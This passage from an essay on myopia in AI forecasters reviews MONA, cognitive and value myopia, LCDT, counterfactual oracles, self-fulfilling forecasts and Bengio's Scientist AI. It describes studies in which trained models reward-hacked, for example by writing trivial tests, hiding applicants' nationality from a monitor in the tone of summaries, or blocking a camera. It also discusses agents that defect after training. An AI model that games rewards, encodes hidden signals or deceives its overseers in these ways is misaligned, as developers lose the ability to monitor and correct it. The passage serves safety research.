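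The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system scores highly through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that a system trained with MONA has an incentive to influence the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary system has an incentive to influence all of them. Because the incentive to influence approval remains, a judge-scored forecaster trained with MONA could still gain by flattering the judge in its current report.

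Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in the two that involved language models. In Test-driven Development, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and the second for passing them. Over ten runs, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. It scored well on its own tests and badly on held-out ones. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the held-out tests. (The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, which they think affected learning in subtle ways.)

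Loan Application is closer to forecasting. The model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In five runs, MONA reached roughly this ceiling and ordinary training exceeded it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

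The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality covertly in its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A second model that monitored the summaries for mentions of nationality detected almost none, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because the ordinary model still hid nationality this way in an experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it instead of penalizing them. A forecaster that writes research notes and then gives a probability based only on those notes could learn a similar code if the final score influenced how it wrote them.

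The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the developer intends the agent to push in one box. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. An agent that optimized one step at a time didn't learn this trick, while agents with longer horizons did. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents cheated only at longer horizons. How far ahead an agent can safely look depends on how many steps the cheat takes, which a developer usually won't know in advance.

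*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent cheated 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. However, in one of Farquhar and colleagues' three trials, the ordinary agent never learned to cheat. They also found that MONA could train an agent out of cheating when it started with a policy that always cheated. This finding is more telling because it suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

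In those PPO runs, the researchers computed approval from the intended behaviour, which made the overseer perfect. Heath replaced that overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best agent didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about whether imperfect approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, and this one had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

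Shortening the horizon doesn't guarantee safer behaviour either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A short-sighted agent could also carry out the first half of a cheat because it happened to look good, then find the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because an overseer won't approve a brilliant move it doesn't understand, such as the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake.

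Whether separate rewards prevent cheating depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In one version of Loan Application, the researchers based approval for each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy responded to it, so the cheating returned even though each step still had its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues allow prediction markets as a source of approval but warn that traders might spot a hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why.

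The same risk applies to the notes behind a Mars forecast. A panel that marked the notes on their reasoning would fit the method. If the developer instead marked them by next year's market price, the mark could depend on the forecast's own effects, because traders might read the forecast and move the price towards it.

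## Does reasoning about the distant future make a forecaster non-myopic?

Episode-level and per-step myopia limit which rewards can influence a forecaster's decisions, but not which years it may think about. Under a stricter, more literal definition, a system is myopic only if it doesn't represent or reason about the future at all. The 2060 forecaster isn't myopic by that standard, because answering its question requires reasoning about the future.

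*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post from July 2023, calls this property *cognitive myopia* and separates it from *value myopia*, which means placing no value on future states or rewards. For a predictor, value myopia amounts to caring only about the accuracy of the next prediction. (The post also covers consequence-blindness, which means choosing an output without regard to its effects.)

A model can have value myopia without cognitive myopia. Suppose a language model has to predict the next move in the record of a chess game between strong players and is scored only on that move. Strong players choose a move for the positions it leads to, so the model predicts better if it works out how the opponent would reply and what would follow. A model that does this looks several moves ahead, so it isn't cognitively myopic, but its only goal may still be to get the next move right.

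### The same forecaster under both tests

Like the chess model, a competent 2060 forecaster has to reason about the future however the developer scores it. Under resolution scoring it has to predict 2060 itself, and under later-forecast scoring, what people will believe next year about 2060. If a judge scores the forecast, a good one will reward sound reasoning about the coming decades. A careless judge might reward a confident tone instead, but the forecaster would then be anticipating the judge's reaction, which is also in the future, even if only a minute away. Under past-question scoring, the developer already knows what happened in 2020, but a model whose information stops in 1990 has to reason about thirty years it has no record of.

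A forecaster could answer without thinking about the future, and so be cognitively myopic, if it had already read the answer or if it reported 5% for every question about a new technology. Neither method is much use for forecasting. The second, for example, would give a first human landing on Mars the same probability as a city there.

Value myopia is easier to satisfy. Under the first three set-ups, a forecaster has it if it cares only about the score for its current answer. Under resolution scoring, the two descriptions of value myopia have different implications. A forecaster that cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction still has a reason to predict accurately about 2060, but one that places no value on future reward does not, because its only reward is thirty-three years away.

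The post argues that ordinary training doesn't make language models value-myopic from one word fragment to the next, even though they predict one fragment at a time. In a transformer, the standard design for these models, the computation for each fragment can use the results of earlier computations. Training therefore adjusts the earlier computations to help predict later fragments too, and a model with limited capacity may give up a little accuracy now for more later. For example, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". In informal experiments at the company Conjecture, researchers trained four models in a way that blocked this preparation. The smallest, with 117 million parameters, did nearly as well as an ordinary model, but the gap widened as the models grew to 1.5 billion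 parameters. The post gives no figures for these results and warns that they aren't strong evidence.

A comment on the post describes a toy system that separates the two properties more clearly. One component receives the number 10 and has to output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55. A weaker component then has to output the eleventh, 89. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two.) The first component could help by outputting 55.0000000000034, which passes on the ninth number, 34, so that the second component only has to add 34 and 55. Training would remove the extra digits, because the first component's score depends only on how close its output is to 55. But if finding the first answer required working out the second, training would teach the first component to work out both. Similarly, a forecaster predicting next year's market price for the Mars question has to reason about 2060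 to get the price right, but it need not try to improve any score except the one for that price.

### What the strict definition is good for

Cognitive myopia can't help a developer choose between long-range forecasters, because it excludes them all. The best argument for cognitive myopia is that a system can't plan for a future it can't model. A forecaster that can't represent the time after training can't plan to behave well during training and defect afterwards, whatever its values are. Value myopia offers less protection, because a forecaster that understands the 2050s but places no value on them would need only a change of values to start planning for them.

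*How LLMs are and are not myopic* therefore suggests that cognitively myopic models wouldn't pursue anything as a means to a later end, but predicts that they would be much less capable. That hardly matters for some jobs. The program in the tariff example, which reads the later news and records yes or no, could do so without predicting what comes next.

Even a system like that could mislead people, because deception doesn't always require a plan. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the examples of an opossum that plays dead by instinct and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. A forecaster with a trained reflex to understate risks could do a lot of damage without thinking ahead.

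### Cognitive myopia and "myopic cognition"

Cognitive myopia is different from *myopic cognition*, the term that Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger use in *Open Problems with Myopia*. Myopic cognition concerns what a system is internally trying to achieve. Their main example is an agent with a discount rate of zero, which can reason about any date. A forecaster that studied three decades of rocket development solely to get today's answer right could therefore have myopic cognition without being cognitively myopic. The terms are easy to confuse, and the 2023 post at one point uses "myopic cognition" for a system that doesn't think about the future.

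Xu and Hubinger say it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. They use a variation on their button example to show that a discount rate of zero doesn't fully capture it. Pressing the button still earns +1 immediately, but the −10 penalty now goes to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it has reached may be past step 1,000 itself. If it thinks the chance of that is above 10%, it expects to lose by pressing, so it doesn't press, even though it cares only about its current reward. A forecaster that wasn't sure whether it was still in training might act as if it cared about future reward for a similar reason.

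Safety also depends on the goal that the agent pursues myopically. An agent could have the immediate goal of doing well in training, and it would then perform well there but still be unsafe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that training would produce such a goal, because it seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives. They also point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. So however patient a forecaster seemed, its answers couldn't rule out a myopic objective. Knowing that its objective was myopic also wouldn't be enough to show that it was safe.

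### Objectives over the world, experience and output

In an earlier exchange with Abram Demski, Hubinger tried to specify the kind of objective he wanted by sorting objectives according to what they are about.

An objective can be about *states of the world*. For example, a forecaster whose objective is for its Mars forecast to match what happens in 2060 could achieve it by interfering with the Mars programme. An objective can also be about the system's *own experience*, such as receiving a good score. Hubinger worried that a system with this kind of objective might gather resources to run simulations of itself having that experience. He preferred objectives about the system's *output* alone. A forecaster with such an objective tries to output the best prediction it can and disregards the prediction's consequences. Another commenter added that "output" has to mean the result as the program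 defines it mathematically, because an objective about the contents of a memory chip would be about the world.

Demski replied that anyone can rewrite a goal over states as a goal over outputs. Suppose a forecaster's goal is for people to live on Mars, and it predicts a 30% chance of that if it reports 0.30 and a 33% chance if it reports 0.60, because the higher number attracts investors. An objective that assigns a value of 0.30 to the output "0.30" and 0.33 to the output "0.60" mentions only outputs, yet it leads to the same choice, reporting 0.60. Demski assumed that Hubinger meant to allow only sufficiently simple objectives over outputs. Hubinger had almost written "simple" but didn't think simplicity was the right measure. He suggested "a function of the output that doesn't go through the consequences of said output".

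The amended wording excludes the Mars objective, because its values come from a calculation of what each report would cause. But two objectives that assign the same value to every output can now be classified differently, depending on where the values came from. This distinction is difficult to apply to a trained system. If a panel of Mars enthusiasts rewards high reports because they attract investors, the forecaster may learn to favour them without ever calculating their consequences. Since the panel did calculate them, it is unclear whether the forecaster's objective "goes through" those consequences.

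### Whose plan has the inspector found?

A developer who can't infer the forecaster's objective from its answers has to look inside the model. As with Hubinger's market-making proposal, multi-step planning found there may belong to someone the forecaster is modelling, such as a space agency director who compares launch schedules by what each would achieve by 2055. A verifier that can't distinguish the director's planning from the forecaster's would flag the forecaster as non-myopic for modelling the director accurately.

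*How complex are myopic imitators* gives a criterion for separating them. It describes an AI that generates candidate answers and passes them through evaluators that choose among them. A *decision point* is an evaluator whose choice could become the AI's final output, and the AI is myopic if all its decision points are. The evaluator that chooses between reporting 0.2 and 0.3 is a decision point, so it has to be myopic. The evaluator that represents the director's choice of launch schedule doesn't have to be, because its choice can't become the AI's final output.

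The post acknowledges that this stops working when candidate answers mix with other information, and suggests instead measuring the share of influence that comes from myopic evaluators. A forecaster could easily create that problem by imagining an expert's answer and reporting the expert's number, because the imagined choice would then be the output. The analysis also assumes that a model contains something like neat computer programs, and the post's author is confident that current deep-learning systems don't.

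Interpretability researchers can sometimes find plans in the computations inside trained networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives evidence that an agent plans internally when it plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference presentation, researchers identify a trained network's plans, its model of what actions lead to, and roughly how it values the results. A plan found in a Sokoban agent is clearly the agent's own, because the puzzle has only one player.

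In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the network behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero, using puzzles with a known best line of play. Cruz replaced the network's internal activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. Replacing the activity at squares where the player would move later often had a clear effect. Replacing it at squares where only the opponent would move had no significant direct effect, although Cruz could still decode information about the opponent's replies from the network's activity.

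This is close to a distinction between the network's own plans and those of someone it models. But Cruz wasn't testing for that distinction, and notes that the method can miss indirect effects. The network also uses the opponent's replies to calculate its own best move, so it doesn't need to keep the two players' plans separate.

Finding a plan in a language model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, encoded information suitable for planning at a line break but still relied on the last word. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found a representation that affects what a model does next. They gave a coding model short lists of subtasks and located 122 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) whose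 combined output encoded the next subtask. From this output, they could correctly describe the subtask more than 90% of the time, three word fragments before the model began to write it. When they inserted the same output into a program in another language, the model carried out the subtask there in 96% of cases.

The subtasks came from the prompt, and the main experiments didn't compare a goal the model was pursuing with one it was attributing to somebody else. The model also seemed to reread the prompt to work out its current goal, instead of carrying a fixed goal forward. If a forecaster works this way, an inspector looking for a stored long-term goal may not find one, even if the forecaster keeps returning to the same goal.

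Some evidence suggests that language models distinguish between people, at least when representing emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has nearly unrelated internal representations for the emotions of the current speaker and those of the other person in a conversation. However, the model uses the same two sets of representations for any two speakers, including characters called only Person 1 and Person 2, and has no special set for the AI assistant. If it represents plans in the same way, an inspector could separate the speaker's plans from another person's but couldn't tell whether the speaker was a character the model was playing.

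Some of a model's own internal state may persist while it plays a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that models largely keep their internal representations of which statements are true while playing characters who say otherwise, though deeper character training begins to shift these representations. The measurements cover facts, not plans, and may partly reflect how likely a statement is to appear in text.

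A developer would also need reliably labelled examples of both kinds of planning to check whether a verifier works. Smith and colleagues describe the same problem for deception detectors. Researchers often use fictional scenarios to get a model to deceive, and it is unclear whether the model then intends to deceive anyone or is only playing a part. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the scenario to see what the behaviour depends on. A developer could likewise give the space agency's director a different ambition and check whether the forecaster changes only its prediction of the director or also its behaviour towards its own users.

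That test assumes that the model and its characters have separate goals, which is disputed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a range of views. At one extreme, the model has its own goals and plays the assistant as a role. At the other, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals. Anthropic doesn't think the evidence settles the matter.

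One of its experiments resembled a forecasting task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user asked for a dice calculation, which the model prefers, or for help with poisoning a city's water, which it disfavors. It continued with the result leading to the dice calculation 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many such messages, the version of the model from before assistant training typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The model may have adopted the assistant's preferences as its own, or the assistant's character may be influencing text that the model writes as other people. Under either explanation, a forecaster with this bias would overstate the chance of outcomes it preferred, and a verifier that searched only for multi-step plans could easily miss the bias.

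## Which effects of its own forecast influence what the forecaster says?

When an inspector finds a plan inside a forecaster, it is hard to tell whose plan it is, so some researchers define myopia by what influences the forecaster's choice of answer. They ask whether the forecaster would have reported a different number if its report were going to affect the world differently.

Let r be the probability that the 2060 forecaster reports, and let Y(r) be the outcome if it reports r: 1 if people are living on Mars on the day and 0 if they aren't. The outcome may depend on r because investors and governments may read the forecast. S(r, y) is the score for reporting r when the outcome is y. Under the Brier rule S(r, y) = −(r − y)², so higher scores are better. A fully *consequence-sensitive* forecaster chooses r to maximize

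E[S(r, Y(r))].

A *consequence-blind* forecaster chooses r to maximize

E[S(r, Y)],

where Y keeps the same distribution whichever r the forecaster considers.

Let p(r) be the probability of a settlement if the forecaster reports r. Its expected Brier loss is p(r)(1 − p(r)) + (r − p(r))². A blind forecaster treats p as a constant, so it minimizes only the second term, by reporting p. A sensitive forecaster can also reduce the first term by choosing a report that makes a settlement closer to certain or impossible. This gives it a motive to issue a *self-fulfilling forecast*, one that helps make itself true because people believe it or act on it.

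A blind forecaster may know exactly how p varies with r, as long as that knowledge plays no part in its choice. But it still has to hold some distribution fixed. It could use the probability of a settlement if nobody reads the forecast, the probability given the report it actually makes, or an average over the reports it might make. These probabilities are close if the forecast has little influence, but they can differ a lot if many people trust the forecaster.

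*How LLMs are and are not myopic* applies the same idea to actions in general. It argues that ordinary training on human-written text favors consequence-blindness, because the text already exists and the model's outputs can't change it. A comment on the post gives an example in which the second answer is always 0 when the first is 0, but is hard to predict when the first is 1. A model that steered toward easy predictions would give 0 as the first answer too often. Training doesn't reward this, because the model predicts the second answer from the true first answer, not from its own prediction of it.

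According to the post, a consequence-blind model has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown as a means to something else. It could still value those things for their own sake, or imitate someone who pursues them. For example, a consequence-blind forecaster asked what a Mars lobbyist would say might answer 0.60 because the lobbyist wants to attract investors.

### Fitting the map to the territory

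In machine learning, a *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing how to adjust a model. *Partial Agency*, an essay by Abram Demski, uses the idea to describe systems that optimize through one channel of influence and ignore another. A forecaster could reduce its loss by changing its report to fit the world or by changing the world to fit its report. Developers want it to do only the first.

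The formulas above show what a stop-gradient removes. As r changes, the slope of the expected Brier loss is

2(r − p(r)) + p′(r)(1 − 2r),

where p′(r) is how quickly the probability of a settlement rises with the report. A stop-gradient on p deletes the second term. Training then stops adjusting the report only when r = p(r), which means that the forecast is correct given that people have read it. If the second term stays in and higher reports encourage settlement, the forecaster shades a low forecast downwards, because an unlikely event is easier to predict once it is even less likely. (If the chance is 30% at a report of 0.30, and each extra 0.10 in the report adds one percentage point, it reports 0.275.)

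Demski argues that supervised learning, in which a model learns from questions paired with answers, tends to ignore an answer's effects on other questions, for much the same reason that training need not reward distorting Monday's forecast to help on Tuesday. The part of a network that distorts today's answer takes the whole penalty, while every part that can answer tomorrow's easier question shares the benefit. Demski acknowledges that this argument fails if a single planner inside the network produces both answers, since the planner then gets the whole benefit of the distortion.

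It also doesn't cover effects on the current score. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, described a model whose goal is for a certain memory location to hold a low loss. The model would answer well while that was the best way to keep the number low, but a capable enough version might output a string that exploited a software flaw and overwrote the number. Another commenter expected training to find simpler goals, much as animals avoid pain rather than try to spread their DNA. Demski agreed that a model like Dai's was possible, and concluded that myopia may be a weaker condition than optimizing in only one direction.

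### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A developer can also cut the connection between report and outcome physically. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A random device decides whether anyone will read each answer. If someone reads it, the oracle gets a fixed reward whatever it said. If the device seals the answer, the oracle's reward depends on how well the answer matches what then happens. With a probability ε of sealing, the expected reward is

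ε · E[S(r, Y) | sealed] + (1 − ε) · constant.

Only the first part depends on r, so the oracle reports the probability of the event in a world where nobody reads its answer. Most of its answers are read, but influencing those readers doesn't improve its score. If reading the forecast changes the probability of the event, readers get a somewhat inaccurate answer, because the oracle has left out that effect.

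A sealed answer to the Mars question would have to stay unread until 2060. A developer who asked 10,000 such questions and sealed the answers to 1% of them would have nothing to train on for thirty-three years, and then about 100 answers to score.

The developer doesn't have to wait for the outcome if the oracle predicts a panel's opinion instead of the event. The panel studies the Mars question and writes down a probability, j, without seeing the oracle's answer, r. A program then computes the score, −(r − j)², and the developer can unseal the answer as soon as the score is recorded. This would be useful if the panel needed a month for each question, because the oracle could answer the other 99% immediately without the panel. However, the oracle would be forecasting the panel's opinion about 2060, so it would reproduce the panel's mistakes.

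The panel must also not see anything derived from the forecast, which is harder to arrange than sealing one file. If a panel member consults another copy of the oracle, sealing one copy's answer no longer keeps the world free of such answers. The copies could then learn from one another's influence, and manipulative forecasts could earn rewards again. One remedy is to use the same random draw to seal every copy's answer. But an oracle that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles chose in the past could still find a connection that sealing doesn't remove.

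### Treating other people's decisions as fixed

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes changing how an agent reasons without changing how it is scored. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best expected effects. An agent using "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT) does the same, but assumes that its action can't affect any other agent's decision or any later decision of its own. It replaces each of those decisions with a fixed distribution, based on its prior belief about what it will do.

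Suppose a report of 0.60 would persuade the director of a space agency to fund a mission, and the mission would lead to a settlement. An LCDT forecaster cuts the link into the director's decision, so it treats the chance of funding as the same for every report. The cut doesn't change its model of what funding would lead to. It also applies only while the forecaster is choosing, so at other times the forecaster can hold accurate beliefs about its influence over the director. A commenter on the post notes that LCDT breaks the last link in a chain of influence over a human decision, while a counterfactual oracle breaks the first.

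The post tests LCDT on a simplified version of deception. An agent doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer is present, or in deployment. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and ends the process in both cases. Cooperating earns nothing but moves the agent to the next stage. Under ordinary causal decision theory, the agent sometimes cooperates in the hope of defecting later for more. An LCDT agent believes it can't affect what the overseer does, so it bases its choice only on the deployment case and always defects. The developers want this because they can then catch the agent in training.

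This protection also stops LCDT from working with a judge who reads the report before marking it. The mark is another agent's decision, so an LCDT forecaster expects the same mark whatever it reports and has no reason to prefer one report over another. The post acknowledges that such an agent couldn't even ask someone to open a door. The forecaster can still predict a person's independent answer and be rewarded for matching it, because its report can't affect that person's decision. LCDT therefore works with the same kind of panel as the counterfactual oracle, one that writes down its number without seeing the forecast.

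LCDT also depends on the forecaster's model labelling the agents correctly. If the model represents the director as a collection of neurons, none of which is an agent, LCDT makes no cut and the forecaster can manipulate the director freely. LCDT also makes no cut when influence bypasses agents altogether. If an automated fund buys rocket shares whenever the forecast rises above 0.50, and the forecaster classes the fund as a machine, the forecaster can take the fund's purchases into account when choosing its report.

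### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, is designing Scientist AI, which is meant to predict its own effects without acting on them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a predictor can forecast people's plans, and even the effects of its own published answers, without choosing its answers for those effects. They call such a predictor *disinterested*, meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

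Their target is the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a set of n observations, x is the context of a question, and y is the statement the question is about. The formula contains no preference about whether y is true. Bengio and colleagues count an answer as honest if it reflects this probability, even if limited data make the answer wrong.

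Most text comes from people with their own aims, and a model that imitates it may pick up those aims. This design therefore records each claim as something that someone said. If a rocket company says that people will live on Mars by 2040, the dataset records who said so and when, and the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. The predictor can then treat company optimism as evidence about companies, and has no incentive to copy it.

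*Consequence-invariant training* is training in which the effects of the model's deployed outputs never affect how it is updated or selected. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, each update and the choice of which saved version to keep. The rule excludes rewards for predicted consequences as well as actual ones, so a judge would break it by scoring the Mars forecast on how many investors it would attract, even if the forecast were never published.

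They also define consequence-invariant training formally. One can relabel possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability, for example by swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats alike any two predictors that differ only by such a relabelling.

Their example is a marker that moves one place left or right at each step. The chance of a move to the right equals whatever the predictor forecasts, between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the marker to position 5 without losing accuracy, by forecasting a probable move right whenever the marker was below 5 and a probable move left whenever it was above. But the set-up is symmetrical around 0, and an invariant predictor has to treat −5 as it treats 5, so it can't steer towards either one alone. It could still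 steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. No obvious relabelling swaps a settled Mars for an empty one while keeping every prior probability the same, so for the 2060 question the plain-language rule probably constrains the predictor more than the formal one does.

### Predicting an effect without choosing it

The predictor still has to predict the effects of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating a published forecast as an *intervention*, a change that someone makes from outside the system. A program queries the predictor for p(r), the probability of a settlement if the published forecast is r, at many values of r, such as 0.30 and 0.60. A separate program, the *scaffold*, then searches for a value where r = p(r), which is a forecast that stays correct after people have read it.

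If there are several such values, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can publish the answer that comes closest. The predictor supplies the whole curve p(r) but doesn't search it for the r that would give it the best score. This method lets p vary with r, whereas the blind forecaster's formula treats p as fixed. It also removes the predictor's choice of r, which the sensitive forecaster's formula describes.

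This moves some decisions out of the predictor, but the scaffold around it still has to make them. A network that rates chess moves only makes predictions, yet a program that always plays the top-rated move is a chess player. Similarly, a scaffold that chose the self-consistent forecast most favourable to Mars settlement would be pursuing Mars settlement. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the predictor can be an agent. They want its aims to be in readable code, with a guardrail that withholds any answer predicted to raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

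Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe the same design for general readers and say that its training signal must be "myopic", meaning that it depends only on how accurate the prediction is for the question at hand. They acknowledge that accurately evaluating the "what if you answered q?" questions is an open problem. The problem is severe for the Mars forecast because the developer publishes one forecast and never sees what the others would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding toy cases in which predictions affect outcomes to the data, but it is unclear how well lessons from them would carry over to thirty-three years of space policy.

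### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Removing the reward for steering doesn't guarantee that training won't produce a predictor that steers. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability that it does. They group predictors into bands with about the same training loss and prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

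They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually need many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and to harm 100 users it must approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring the dangerous predictors.

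The bound follows easily from its assumptions, so the argument depends on R and C being small. The figure that assumes independent errors is a poor guide to R, since a single hidden goal could produce all 10,000 errors together. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They reply that a predictor with such a goal would have to make a coherent set of safety errors while staying accurate elsewhere, and that few predictors at any level of loss would do both. This is plausible, but they can't compute R or C, and they note that searching for dangerous predictors could refute the claim that R is small but couldn't prove it.

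The accuracy argument also assumes large amounts of data and computation. The paper specifies what the step that labels claims and facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. The safety argument covers a single predictor, excludes misuse and honest mistakes, and requires that the ideal Bayesian answers would themselves be safe to publish behind the guardrail. The predictor is supposed to start from random parameters, so the design excludes an existing language model retrained on forecasting questions, even if the retraining were consequence-invariant. Such a model might already have picked up people's goals from its original training text.

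The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the people behind the project haven't thought through what would happen if it succeeded, that it would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method would fall short in both theory and practice. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 paper partly answers this last point, since its predictor models its own published answers. Introducing an interview with Bengio in May 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reported further criticisms that the approach might be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter because frontier systems are advancing so quickly.

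### What can reach the score in each set-up

The four scoring set-ups differ in which effects of a report can change its own score.

| Set-up | What the report can affect before its score is final | Is the training consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Past-question scoring | Nothing, because the answer is already on file | Yes, unless results in use decide which model the developer keeps |
| Judge scoring | The judge's opinion of the report | No, if the judge reads the report before giving a mark |
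| Later-forecast scoring | The later forecast or price | Only if nobody involved in the later forecast learns of the report |
| Resolution scoring | Events up to 2060, including the settlement itself | Only if the report stays unread until then |

The exception for past-question scoring matters because developers usually watch how a model performs once they release it. Suppose a developer trains five forecasters on old questions, lets the public use all five for a year and keeps the one whose forecasts came true most often. This selection could favour a tendency to issue self-fulfilling forecasts even though no update rewarded it, as with the earlier choice among 1,000 copies. The developer could avoid this by choosing among the five based on their forecasts for old questions held back from training.

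Bengio and colleagues partly blame AI misalignment on training from human feedback, because it rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. A judge who reads the forecast before scoring it gives the forecaster the same incentive.

Retraining can still let a forecast's effects influence what the forecaster says, whichever set-up is used. Suppose the developer publishes the forecaster's answers in 2026 and retrains it in 2031 on questions that have resolved since then. Nothing the forecaster outputs during retraining can change how those questions resolved, but some of the outcomes came about because people read the 2026 forecasts. When the forecaster answers the same questions again, the habits that produced the self-fulfilling forecasts score well, and training strengthens them.

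Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be added to the dataset as ordinary records for a new training run. Each run is then consequence-invariant given its own data, but it is less clear that the whole sequence of runs is. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a similar problem for language models trained on text that language models wrote. A developer could leave out questions that the published forecasts might have affected, or include each published forecast in the background information so that the model can learn the forecast's effects.

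A forecaster can also respond to some effects of its forecast and ignore others. Suppose it believes the chance of a Mars settlement is 0.05 but reports 0.20, because a panel that dislikes extreme numbers will score it today. It would report something else to a different panel, but it would report 0.20 to this one even if that number were certain to end the Mars programme. It is myopic at both the episode level and the step level, and it ignores everything its report does after the panel scores it. It isn't consequence-blind, though, because it chooses its report for its effect on the panel.

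Another forecaster might report 0.60 to the same panel because it wants investors to fund a settlement, and accept a worse score for it. Both forecasters mislead their readers, but sealing the report until the panel had written down its own number would remove only the first one's reason to do so. The second would still want to report 0.60 if it expected investors to read the forecast afterwards. The developer would have to rely on training to weaken that habit, since the forecaster would lose points each time it reported 0.60.

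## What if publishing the forecast changes the outcome or the judge?

A forecaster that overstates the chance of a Mars settlement to attract investors accepts a worse score. A self-fulfilling forecast can influence events without worsening the score, because the influence makes the forecast more accurate. Demski noted that absolute myopia, or per-step myopia, doesn't rule this out. A system that cares only about the reward for its current output can still choose strategically among self-fulfilling prophecies, because the choice increases that reward.

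Hubinger made a similar point about a model that predicts a person's verdict, in a footnote to *AI safety via market making*. According to the footnote, pure prediction is "not inherently myopic" because a prediction can affect whether it comes true. Hubinger thought prediction could still be myopic if the model behaved like a counterfactual oracle rather than a "Predict-O-Matic".

In Demski's October 2019 story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine built only to predict, the characters disagree about what such a machine would do. An intern argues that several different predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine would have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician replies that ordinary learning only moves outputs towards past observations, and could settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, cycle or wander forever. An economist worries that rewarding people for improving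 predictions also rewards them for making the world more chaotic. Demski later declined to endorse any of the characters' views.

### A forecast that a bank will fail

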